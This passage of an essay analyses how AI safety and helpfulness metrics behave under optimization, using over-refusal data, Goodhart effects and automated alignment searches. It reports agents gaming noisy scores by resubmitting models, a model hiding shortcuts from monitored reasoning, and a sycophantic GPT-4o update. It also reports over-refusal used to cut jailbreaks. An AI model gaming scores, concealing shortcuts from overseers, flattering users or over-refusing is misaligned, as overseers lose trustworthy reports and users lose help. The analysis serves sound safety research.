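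A badly built safety score can hide a real pattern. Deniz and colleagues compared their results with an existing leaderboard whose safety score averages nine tests. Seven measure whether a model refuses harmful prompts, and two measure whether software flags harmful language in its output. The seven refusal tests together ranked the models much as the new prompts did (a correlation of 0.670 on Kendall's τ, which compares rankings pair by pair). The two language tests tended to rank them in the opposite order. The average of all nine had a correlation of −0.016 with the new prompts, which is no better than a random ordering. In the main comparison of 14 models, Qwen3.5-27B came last on the leaderboard and third on the new prompts.

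A developer who plotted that average against over-refusal would probably see no clear trend and might conclude that a model can be made safer without refusing more harmless requests. Plotting the refusal tests separately would be much more informative, and it only requires finding out what went into the average.

### Training runs that stayed near one line

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studies agents, models that act through software tools instead of only answering questions. In one task, the agent is asked to raise a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without being told the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 mg and updated the record, scoring 1 out of 3 for safety and 3 out of 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose and scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

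Plaut ran 27 models on 144 such tasks from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which another model simulates the tools, so the actions have no real effects. Two grader models scored every transcript for safety and for helpfulness. Plaut then trained four models on pairs of transcripts for the same task, making each model more likely to act as in the higher-scoring transcript. Some runs rewarded only safety or only helpfulness, some rewarded one and then the other, and some rewarded the average of the two. Plaut used half of the tasks for training and half for testing, and scored each test with the grader that had not been used in training.

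Plaut measured how much each run changed a model's safety and helpfulness scores. The changes fell near a downward-sloping line that accounts for 77% of the variation (R² = 0.77), so runs that gained more safety tended to lose more helpfulness. Rewarding both at once gave another point near the same line.

The order of training affected where on the line a model ended up. Plaut compared models trained on both safety and helpfulness, in either order, with models trained on only one of them. On average, 84% of the safety gain remained after later helpfulness training, but almost none of the helpfulness gain remained after later safety training. Two developers who used the same data in a different order could therefore release quite different agents, even if neither meant to favor one objective.

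The tasks don't force this tradeoff. An agent that looks up the information it needs and then acts safely can score 3 on both measures, and the training data included transcripts from models that did well on both. Plaut's training runs may not have produced this behavior because they had far fewer pairs for training on both objectives together (2,093 and 3,580 for the two graders, compared with more than 10,000 for either objective alone). The study also covers only one training method, one benchmark and four fairly small models.

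### Why both results can be true

Al Hasan and Biswas compared models from different developers, while Plaut compared variants of the same models. Suppose each model has a level of caution t and a level of confusion s, which measures how poorly it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. More caution lowers harmful compliance and raises over-refusal, while more confusion raises both. In the simplest version, the harmful compliance rate is h = s − t and the over-refusal rate is r = s + t. The table gives both rates, harmful compliance first, for three developers who each try three levels of caution.

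| | Lax (t = −2) | Medium (t = 0) | Strict (t = 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer 1 (s = 4) | 6%, 2% | 4%, 4% | 2%, 6% |
| Developer 2 (s = 6) | 8%, 4% | 6%, 6% | 4%, 8% |
| Developer 3 (s = 8) | 10%, 6% | 8%, 8% | 6%, 10% |

Within each row, the two rates add up to the same total, so a developer who lowers one by a point raises the other by a point. Across all nine models, the correlation between the rates is zero. More generally, when s and t vary independently, the correlation is (Var(s) − Var(t)) / (Var(s) + Var(t)). It is −1 when the models differ only in caution, and it rises toward 1 as differences in confusion grow relative to differences in caution.

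Real models are messier, but the audit shows traces of the same structure. From Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B to Llama-3.3-70B, over-refusal on OR-Bench fell from 11.12% to 3.67% to 0.26%, while harmful compliance rose from 0.30% to 0.46% to 4.36%. That looks like less caution, though the last model is much larger and was judging its own answers. Qwen-2-7B was more cautious than Qwen-1.5-7B, but Qwen-2.5-7B then improved on both rates, which looks like less confusion. Plaut's data also fit this pattern. Safety and helpfulness were almost unrelated across the transcripts of the 27 models (R² = 0.01), although the training runs based on those transcripts stayed near a line.

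A hospital choosing among finished models should therefore use the chart that compares them, since it may find one that is better on both measures. A developer adjusting its own model needs a chart of that model's variants. If developer 3 looked only at the chart of all nine models, it might expect to gain safety without losing helpfulness, and then find that every adjustment for safety made its model less helpful. With only the chart of its own variants, it might think no developer could get below a total of 16 points, although developer 1 has already reached 8.

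The line depends on the method even for a single model. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), an earlier study that Plaut co-wrote, tried telling agents to quit when a task seemed risky. Claude 4 Sonnet gained 1.215 points of safety and lost 0.015 points of helpfulness, both on scales from 0 to 3. Across models, helpfulness fell by an average of 0.03 points. Telling agents that they could quit, without stressing safety, raised safety by only 0.17 points on average.

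How much helpfulness an agent seems to lose when it is made safer also depends on how graders define helpfulness. Plaut found that under ToolEmu's original instructions, graders were essentially supposed to judge whether the agent had completed the task safely, and removed the references to safety to measure helpfulness alone. A grader who followed the original wording would give a lower helpfulness score to the agent that guessed the metformin dose, so training it to ask first would appear to reduce helpfulness less, or not at all.

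The amount of helpfulness lost for each gain in safety need not be constant either. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2025) studies steering, which means adding a chosen vector to a model's internal activity while it runs. Under the paper's theoretical assumptions, desired behavior increases in proportion to the vector's length, but the harm to the model's basic abilities increases with the square of the length, so doubling the length doubles the gain and quadruples the harm. Weak steering therefore does little harm relative to its benefit, and a developer who measured the harm only at a strong setting would overestimate the harm from a small improvement.

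### Objectives that are not on the chart

A chart with two axes can't show how an assistant treats different groups of people. Al Hasan and Biswas studied this using ToxiGen. Comparing raw refusal rates would be misleading, because prompts about some groups are toxic more often. Suppose a model refuses 50% of toxic prompts and 10% of harmless ones, whichever group they mention. If 70% of the prompts about one group are toxic and 30% of those about another, the model refuses 38% of the first set and 22% of the second, even though it treats both groups the same.

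The researchers corrected for this by calculating what each group's refusal rate would be if its share of toxic prompts matched the whole benchmark's. In the made-up example, if half the benchmark's prompts were toxic, both groups would have a refusal rate of 30%. The researchers also compared refusals of harmless prompts directly. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of harmless ToxiGen prompts overall but 16.32% of those that mentioned Jewish people. One of its predecessors, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

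Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that models protect disabled people less well than racial and religious groups. Their figures support this for Airavata, which gave unsafe answers to 8.99% of toxic prompts about mental disability, its highest rate for any group. But the figures don't support it for every model. DeepSeek-R1-7B had its lowest rate, 0.05%, on prompts about mental disability and its highest, 0.59%, on prompts about Jewish people. A company that cares about equal treatment needs these figures for the model it plans to use.

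The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows how a missing objective can lead to a bad release. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

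Before release, the company ran its usual checks. Results were generally good in the automated tests, which it describes as a proxy for how useful the model is, and in the small user trials. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. On a chart of safety against user approval, the update would probably have looked at least as good as the version it replaced.

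The expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, had only vague doubts about this one. Some were more concerned about the change in its tone and style, and nobody explicitly identified sycophancy as a problem during this testing. The company released the update despite those doubts because its numbers were good.

OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on April 24, and it reached everyone the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first public statement, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and mentioned that 500 million people used ChatGPT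 each week.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Its researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model. But none of the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy. User ratings were a poor substitute, because people often like to hear that they are right. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in their human evaluators to look preferable without giving better answers.

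The company then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It said it would treat problems with honesty, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even if the user trials looked good and the only evidence of a problem came from proxy measures or testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, give more weight to hands-on testing, and explain each update's known limitations on release. In its first statement, it had promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

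A sycophancy test addresses the omission that caused this failure, but the next failure will probably come from a different omission. Giving testers more influence is a more general remedy, though testers may also feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. The company could have asked the uneasy testers for examples, written a few dozen messages in which a user proposes something unwise, and compared the old and new versions' replies. That would have taken perhaps a day or two, about as long as restoring the old model.

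## What happens when automated search optimizes the metrics

A developer comparing three settings can read the answers behind each score. An automated search may try hundreds of training methods and keep the one that scores highest, without anyone reading most of the answers. A proxy that works for comparing three options can fail in such a search, because selecting the highest score favors options whose scores are too high for their actual safety or helpfulness.

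### Why the winning score is usually too high

Suppose an option's score is its real worth plus an error unrelated to that worth. The option with the highest score is usually both good and helped by an error in its favor. Its score is therefore too high on average, even if the errors average zero across all the options.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the case in which worth and error both follow a normal distribution. If X is the worth, Z is the error (zero on average) and s is the score, the expected worth of an option with that score is

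E[X | s] = E[X] + (s − E[X]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

In a hypothetical search, worth has a standard deviation of 3 points and the error has one of 4, so only 9/25, or 36%, of the winner's lead over an average option is real. With three options, the winner leads by about 4.2 points, of which 1.5 are real, and with 3,000 options, it leads by about 17.7, of which 6.4 are real. The longer search still finds a better option, but the score overstates that option's worth by 11.3 points instead of 2.7, which matters if the developer is giving up something else to get it.

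The outcome is much worse if a few options are broken in a way that the test rewards. For example, a model that answers every request with gibberish never produces unsafe content. Suppose one option in 1,000 is broken in this way, gets the highest possible score, and is worth 20 points less than an average option.

| Options tried | Real lead if none is broken | Chance that at least one is broken | Average real lead of the winner |
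| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.3% | 1.5 |
| 20 | 3.4 | 2% | 2.9 |
| 150 | 4.8 | 14% | 1.3 |
| 3,000 | 6.4 | 95% | −18.7 |

A developer who compared only three options would almost never encounter a broken one and could reasonably conclude that the test works, even though it is useless for picking the best of 3,000. The table covers the case where nobody checks the winner before using it. Reading a few of the winner's answers would expose gibberish but miss subtler faults.

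### When the score leaves something out

A score can also be accurate about what it covers and still leave out something that matters. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyze a machine that works for a person who cares about several features of the world. They call these features "attributes", though Keeney's term "objectives" is closer. The machine's score depends on only some of the features. The person's utility rises with every feature, but the features share limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The machine keeps changing the world until its score is as high as possible.

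If this process settles, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the machine could lower an omitted feature further and use the freed resources to improve one that the metric includes.

Whether this is a disaster depends on how low the omitted features can go and how much the person minds. Let U(s) be the person's utility in state s, and let a state be possible when C(s) ≤ 0. Suppose that for any level u, the possible states with U(s) ≥ u form a closed and bounded set. This roughly means that if the machine changes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or undesirable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing any incomplete score then eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough. The set is closed and bounded, for example, under a suitable form of diminishing returns,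 in which each extra unit of a feature adds less value for the resources it takes.

Their example is a system that recommends posts. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Attention is limited, so the squares of the four levels can't add up to more than 100. The score counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and the system moves resources evenly from the second pair to the first.

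| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Score | Total value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises at every step, but the total value climbs to 20 and then drops below where it started. A designer who checked the system halfway would see a real improvement and find that the score was working well. The final loss is small only because no level can go below zero in this example.

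Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to make the machine leave the omitted features unchanged, so that any gain in the score is a gain in value. This is hard to enforce because there may be many of them and nobody has a full list. The other is for the person to revise the score at regular intervals. The recommender's designers could start by scoring revenue and engagement, which yield the most value for the resources they use, and stop when all four levels reach 5. This works if the machine wastes nothing that it takes from the omitted features and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If the machine might be wasteful, the only way to rule out a loss is to switch it off immediately.

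A minimum standard is a weaker version of the first remedy. A developer whose search rewards low harmful compliance can reject any model with an over-refusal rate above 3%, which limits how much helpfulness the model can lose in the search. The theory also matters less while a model is far from the frontier and training can lower both rates at once.

### When the score covers everything

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) extend this work in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* by studying scores that rise with every feature people care about but trade the features off at the wrong rates. They prove that if the possible outcomes are bounded, every point on the frontier, including the one people like least, maximizes some score of this kind.

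They describe an AI agent that runs a restaurant and is scored on both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. As an illustration, suppose the squares of the two levels can't add up to more than 100, and the owner values both equally. The best outcome is about 7.1 of each, or 14.1 in total. If the agent's score gives meals ten times the weight of satisfaction, the agent will choose about 9.9 for meals and 1.0 for satisfaction, or 10.9 in total. The owner gets a busy restaurant with unhappy customers, even though the agent measured satisfaction accurately and its score included it.

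The developer's exchange rate w between harmful compliance and over-refusal carries the same risk. If the developer sets w far too high when choosing among settings A, B and C, the worst result is C, which refuses 8% of harmless requests. An automated search with the same w could produce settings much more extreme than C.

Cross and colleagues also consider scores that are right about nearly every outcome. In their railway example, an agent controls two switches with four possible arrangements. Its score is right for three of them, but the fourth, in which two trains collide, scores highest. An agent that maximizes this score will choose the collision. Cross and colleagues say they have shown only that such scores exist, and that they don't know how likely training is to produce one.

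One safeguard they favor is to optimize less hard. A quantilizer picks at random from a top-scoring share of the options instead of taking the one with the highest score. In the made-up search of 3,000 options, about three are broken. Picking at random from the top 300 gives about a 1% chance of getting a broken one, and the choice is worth 2.9 points more than an average option. Taking the top score gives −18.7. The developer gives up the chance of finding the best option in return for a much smaller chance of a terrible one.

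Scores often get the trade-offs wrong by rewarding a means to an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyzes an agent that can wait in a useful intermediate state or go on to a goal worth M. After reaching the goal, the agent spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the score gives even M/20 for each step in the intermediate state, the agent scores highest by staying there forever. With M = 100, waiting earns 5 points per step, while reaching the goal once every 1,000 steps earns an average of 0.1 per step. Keeney objected to scoring means alongside ends because it counts the same benefit twice. Under heavy optimization, it may also lead the agent never to pursue the end.

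### Early measurements with language models

Gao and colleagues measured how a proxy becomes less reliable as language models are optimized against it. Their proxies were reward models, which predict which of two answers people would prefer and supply the score in training. Because human judgments are expensive, the researchers used a large reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, optimized answers against the smaller ones, and checked the results with the large one.

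They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score wins. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself so that it earns higher scores. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimized model's answers have moved from the original's. The true score R, measured from the starting point, closely followed

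R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

α reflects how much the proxy helps at first, and β reflects how quickly it stops helping. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Past the peak, the true score declines while the proxy score keeps rising. For best-of-n, d² = log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 0.66 for three answers, 2.4 for 1,000 and 3.2 for 60,000. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the true score for best-of-n would peak at about 1,400 answers.

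The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more judgments, generally gave better results. A penalty for moving away from the original model, which developers often use as a safeguard, had much the same effect on the true score as stopping early. The decline in the true score also means that ordinary random error can't be the whole explanation. If the errors were normally distributed, a higher proxy score would always mean a higher true score on average, even if the true score fell short of the proxy score.

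Those experiments used GPT-3 models and an artificial judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested newer methods that train a model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's judgments as a stand-in for the truth. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer. Correcting for length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

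### Automated alignment researchers

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* reported a much larger test from Anthropic, in which AI agents searched for training methods. Each agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the literature, proposed a method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes, received the scores and tried again. Five agents worked in parallel on each alignment failure for up to 48 hours. Across all the failures, agents proposed 1,601 methods.

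The ten failures were sycophancy, compliance with jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, concealing uncertainty and reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for what the user wants). Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved, (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline), and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that achieves 80%, 80% and 10% on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. If any benchmark fails to improve, the score is zero, so an agent can't score well by improving only the easy ones.

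The researchers added several protections:

- They rejected a method if it clearly lowered the model's results on MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic) or IFEval (following instructions).
- They kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents.
- They tested the best methods with Petri, a behavioral audit that an AI model runs and grades.

The agents improved the score on all ten failures, achieving between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the possible improvement. The top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for every failure. In the Petri audits, the selected methods made the models safer in almost every comparison, and they also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

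This is good evidence that proxies can hold up under a search of this size. The capability check was weaker than it sounds, though. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten selected methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check let these through because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. It ruled out a collapse in capability, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, but did not show that the models were as capable as before.

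Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The researchers could not test and improve their ideas, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They also warn that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards.

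The size of that bias depends on the noise. If measurement errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest-scoring of 200 equally good methods would look about 14 points better than it is, and the highest-scoring of four about 5 points better. On sycophancy, where the agents tried over 200 methods and people proposed four, the agents scored 26% and people scored 12%. Noise of this size could explain more than half of that 14-point lead, but only a small part of the agents' lead on jailbreaks, where they scored 67% and people scored 10%.

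Some agents tried to exploit the noise. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. One resubmission reached the top three for its failure, but no flagged method became a reported result. The agents had only been instructed to raise a number and had no jobs to protect, unlike the managers in England who adjusted ambulance times.

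### One benchmark or several

The study's most useful evidence about proxies comes from runs that optimized a single benchmark. A team working on prompt injection achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on the benchmark it was optimizing. On three others that it had never seen, the same method achieved 69.4%, 2.0% and −11.9%, and nobody could have told in advance where the improvement would carry over.

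Three more teams each optimized one jailbreak benchmark, and all three made progress on it. When the researchers tested each team's winner on three held-out benchmarks, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using as many benchmarks as possible. When benchmarks have different faults, there are fewer ways to raise every score without fixing the behavior.

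Even with several benchmarks, methods near the middle of the ranking already achieved most of the benefit. For each of two failures, the researchers audited four methods from different places in the ranking. On deception, where a lower audit score is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5. A method near the bottom of the ranking scored 8.1, one near the middle scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7. The method near the bottom had slightly improved the benchmark results but made the model significantly worse in the audit, and the winner was not measurably safer than the middle method. On prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, the middle method 2.5 and the winner 2.1. This looks like the flattening part of the curves that Gao and colleagues found, without the decline. Eight methods are too few to be sure, and the small models may have been unable to get much safer.

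Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods. Their results support leaving the benchmarks to people. The agents were very good at raising whatever score they were given, but whether that helped depended on which benchmarks were chosen. The agents also couldn't work on a failure that nobody had written a test for.

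### Over-refusal in the automated search

An agent can reduce jailbreaks by making a model refuse more, so it matters whether the researchers measured over-refusal. They list only the three capability tests as checks in the main runs, and none of these measures it. An appendix mentions an over-refusal check for jailbreaks, so they may have used one in the main runs too. They did use one in the runs with a single jailbreak benchmark. On HarmBench, the methods that failed this check achieved 80.1% of the possible improvement, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. One model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

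The researchers also ran week-long searches on two larger models to improve ten kinds of behavior at once. These searches optimized the Petri audit score, so the audit could no longer serve as an independent test. The researchers rejected models that became incoherent, more aware of being tested, significantly worse on any of the ten behaviors, or more likely to refuse harmless requests. On GLM-4-32B, the best accepted model scored 21.6 and the best rejected one scored 48.0. Of the 73 rejected models, 69 failed the over-refusal check. Without that check, the search would have chosen a model that scored more than twice as high but refused more harmless requests.

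This is the pattern that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell predict for an omitted objective, and the minimum standard worked. But the search also selected models that barely met the standard. A model failed if the lower end of the confidence interval for its over-refusal grade was above a fixed line. On GLM-4-32B the winner's lower end was exactly on the line, at 1.024, and on Qwen2.5-72B the winner passed by 0.001. With hundreds of submissions, the winner's safety score is likely to be too high, and the audit is likely to have underestimated its over-refusal. Measuring the winner's over-refusal again on fresh requests would correct for this and take little extra work.

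In another run, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, with a similar check on over-refusal. The resulting model achieved 65% of the possible safety improvement, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Agents like these may therefore soon be useful for training models that people use, which makes it more urgent to get the checks right.

### When training penalizes the evidence

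Google had a less encouraging result in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Before the accident, the written reasoning was a fairly good proxy for what the model did. If the percentages refer to all the shortcuts the model took, someone reading the reasoning could have found about eight in nine of them before the accident and fewer than two in three afterwards. The penalty changed how well the reasoning reflected the behavior, so the fall of 61% overstates any real improvement. A developer who tracked only the openly discussed shortcuts would have thought the penalty worked much better than it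 did.

Anthropic's agents never saw the hidden benchmark, so they could not learn to satisfy it without fixing the behavior. Google's penalty acted directly on the evidence that people would have used to check the model. Google cites the incident as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer can penalize shortcuts it finds in the finished work and keep the reasoning as a separate check on whether the penalty is working.

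## How proxies distort the weights people set

An automated search optimizes for whatever weights people give the measures in its score, so someone has to decide how much each measure should count. This is harder for a proxy than for an objective, because the person must judge what matters and also predict what the proxy leads to. Experiments suggest that people tend to judge what matters but leave out the prediction.

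### What a proxy is worth

Suppose an official is deciding how much a region should spend on cleaner air. The cost could range from $0 to $100 million, and the number of people who fall ill each year could range from 0 to 1,000. The official considers eliminating all 1,000 illnesses worth $100 million. Moving cost from its worst level to its best is then worth as much as doing the same for illnesses, so each attribute gets a weight of 0.5. If all illnesses count equally, preventing one is worth $100,000.

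Suppose the official has figures for emissions instead of illness. Cutting emissions from the highest level to the lowest would prevent only 300 illnesses on average, because smoking and infections cause the rest. The full range of emissions is therefore worth $30 million. Its weight should be 30/130, or 0.23, which leaves 0.77 for cost. An official who keeps both weights at 0.5 values the emissions range at $100 million, more than three times what it is worth by the official's own standard.

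That mistake can change the decision. A $40 million filter would cut emissions by half the range. With a weight of 0.5, the filter looks worth $50 million, so the official orders it. It prevents about 150 illnesses at roughly $267,000 each, although the official had said preventing one was worth $100,000.

If x is the level of the objective and y the level of the proxy, the general rule is

u(y) = E[u(x) | y].

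The utility of a proxy level is the average utility of the outcomes that might come with it, weighted by their probabilities. So two officials who agree on how to trade off illness against money should still weight emissions differently if they disagree about how many illnesses emissions cause.

The rule uses the average of the utilities, which can differ from the utility of the average outcome. For example, high emissions might cause 200 extra illnesses in four years out of five and 700 in the fifth, for an average of 300. If local hospitals can treat only 400 of these patients a year, and an untreated illness is three times as bad as a treated one, the fifth year is as bad as 1,300 treated illnesses (400 + 3 × 300). The average is then equivalent to 420 treated illnesses instead of 300, and the correct weight on emissions rises from 0.23 to about 0.30.

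When the proxy and the objective are linearly related, the conversion between them depends on their correlation, r. If both ranges span the same number of standard deviations, moving the proxy across its whole range moves the objective, on average, across a fraction r of its own range. A correlation of 0.3 gives the 300 illnesses in the example. But a correlation in old data gives the right weight only if it still holds when someone deliberately changes the proxy. It did not hold for the heart drugs that suppressed extra beats, where the correct weight on suppression was negative.

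### The pollution experiment

Fischer and colleagues tested whether people make this conversion. Each participant judged two sets of options for controlling pollution. One set described each option by its cost and the amount of pollution-related illness, and the other replaced illness with the level of emissions. The researchers compared the weight each person gave to emissions with the weight that expected utility theory prescribes.

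This test is fair even to people who care a great deal about illness, because a person's weight on emissions counts as biased only if it is inconsistent with their own preferences about illness and cost. Nearly all the participants gave emissions too much weight, and the bias was large. When the researchers simulated policy decisions with this bias, expected utility fell substantially.

Fischer and colleagues developed three models of how people might arrive at such weights. In the best guess model, a person treats the most likely outcome as certain. In the worst case model, the person treats the worst outcome as certain. In the relative importance model, the person relies on a general attitude, such as "health matters as much as money", without working out how much of one thing a given amount of the other is worth. The table applies simple versions of all three to the invented figures above,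 leaving out the shortage of hospital places.

| How the official sets the weight | Illnesses prevented by the full cut | Value | Weight on emissions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct average | 300 | $30 million | 0.23 |
| Best guess | 200 | $20 million | 0.17 |
| Worst case | 700 | $70 million | 0.41 |
| Relative importance | No forecast | Same as for illness | 0.50 |

The results strongly favored the relative importance model. If that model is right, better data on how emissions cause illness may do little good by themselves, because people who weight emissions by their general attitude to health would not use the data when setting the weight. An analyst would have to build the data into the calculation.

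However, the evidence for this bias is thin. *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015) lists it as the "proxy bias" among the errors that are hard to correct, citing only this experiment as evidence. A later tutorial, *Behavioral Challenges in Policy Analysis with Conflicting Objectives* (Montibeller, 2018), cites the same experiment and no replication. The finding is plausible, but the "nearly all" result comes from one set of participants doing one kind of task.

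### Weights that barely respond to the range

Researchers have tested a closely related error many more times. A weight in this kind of analysis depends on the attribute's range. If the range doubles and each unit keeps its value, the weight should double relative to the others. In *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) asked students to weight six attributes of apartments and six attributes of sites for a natural gas plant. They then changed the range of one attribute in each problem, such as the number of break-ins near the apartments, and asked for new weights.

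The instructions told students to take ranges into account. Twenty students gave 40 new weights, of which 19 moved in the right direction and one was correct. Most weights needed only a small change, so careless answers could have hidden some real adjustment. The researchers therefore ran a simpler experiment in which someone chooses a car by its gas mileage and its weight in pounds, and considers mileage twice as important. An invention doubles every car's mileage, so the range grows from 20 miles per gallon to 40. The ratio of importance should rise from 2:1 to 4:1. Of 34 students, 24 said the ratio should stay the same, and five answered 4:1.

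The students' mistake was understandable, because in ordinary speech importance doesn't depend on which cars are for sale. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggest that when people call something important, they have a plausible range in mind and see no reason to change their answer when the list of options changes.

*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) collects results from several such studies, which use an index that is 1 when people adjust their weights fully and 0 when they don't adjust at all. The average index was 0.34 in each of two studies. One of these, von Nitzsch and Weber's *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, also found that people did better when the researchers inferred weights statistically than when people stated ratios directly.

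How much people adjust their weights depends heavily on how the question is worded. Gregory Fischer compared three methods in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995). According to Monat's summary, the index was 0.12 when people rated importance directly and 0.62 when they used swing weights, which involve comparing the move from worst to best on each attribute. It was between 0.63 and 0.78 when people stated trade-offs, still short of a full adjustment.

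Monat describes a car buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The Accord costs $16,100 and the Cavalier $15,900, but the Accord is better on everything else. The buyer rescales each attribute so that the best car on the list gets 10 and the worst gets 0, which turns a $200 difference in price into the full ten points. With these weights, the Cavalier scores higher overall than the Accord.

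| Adjustment for range | Weight on price | Accord | Cavalier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.70 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Index of 0.62 | 0.51 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Full | 0.18 | 8.2 | 1.8 |

A buyer who adjusts the weights as well as people did with swing weights would still choose the wrong car by a narrow margin. Monat built the example to show the error at its worst, with one heavily weighted attribute that hardly varies between the cars.

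AI developers can easily end up in the same position. Suppose every candidate model has a harmful compliance rate between 1.0% and 1.2%, while over-refusal runs from 2% to 9%. A developer who rescales both measures to the same range and gives safety 70% of the weight will choose a model with 1.0% harmful compliance and 9% over-refusal over one with 1.2% and 2%. These weights imply that reducing harmful compliance by one point is worth about 82 points of over-refusal, though the developer probably only meant that safety matters more than helpfulness.

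Monat's remedy is to set the ends of each scale by what the decision maker can imagine, regardless of the options, and then use ordinary importance weights. A buyer who thinks of car prices as running from $10,000 to $30,000 will hardly notice a $200 difference. This fits the way people seem to think, but von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an intuitive range were no better than the others. The remedy also wouldn't correct the weight on emissions. The official treated a cut that would prevent 300 illnesses as if it would prevent 1,000, and changing the endpoints of the emissions scale wouldn't show how many illnesses a cut prevents. People often fail to adjust for a range even when they are shown it, and they usually aren't shown how much the objective changes over a proxy's range.

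Wrong weights often lead to the same choice as the correct ones. In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's first experiment, using the students' weights instead of the correct ones changed the best option in only three of 40 cases. Setting B in the developer's original table is the best choice for any w from 1 to 5, so a developer who should use 1.5 but uses 4.5 still picks the right setting. If an automated search can produce hundreds of settings between A and C, a small error in w can lead to a different choice.

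### Weights that depend on the layout of the list

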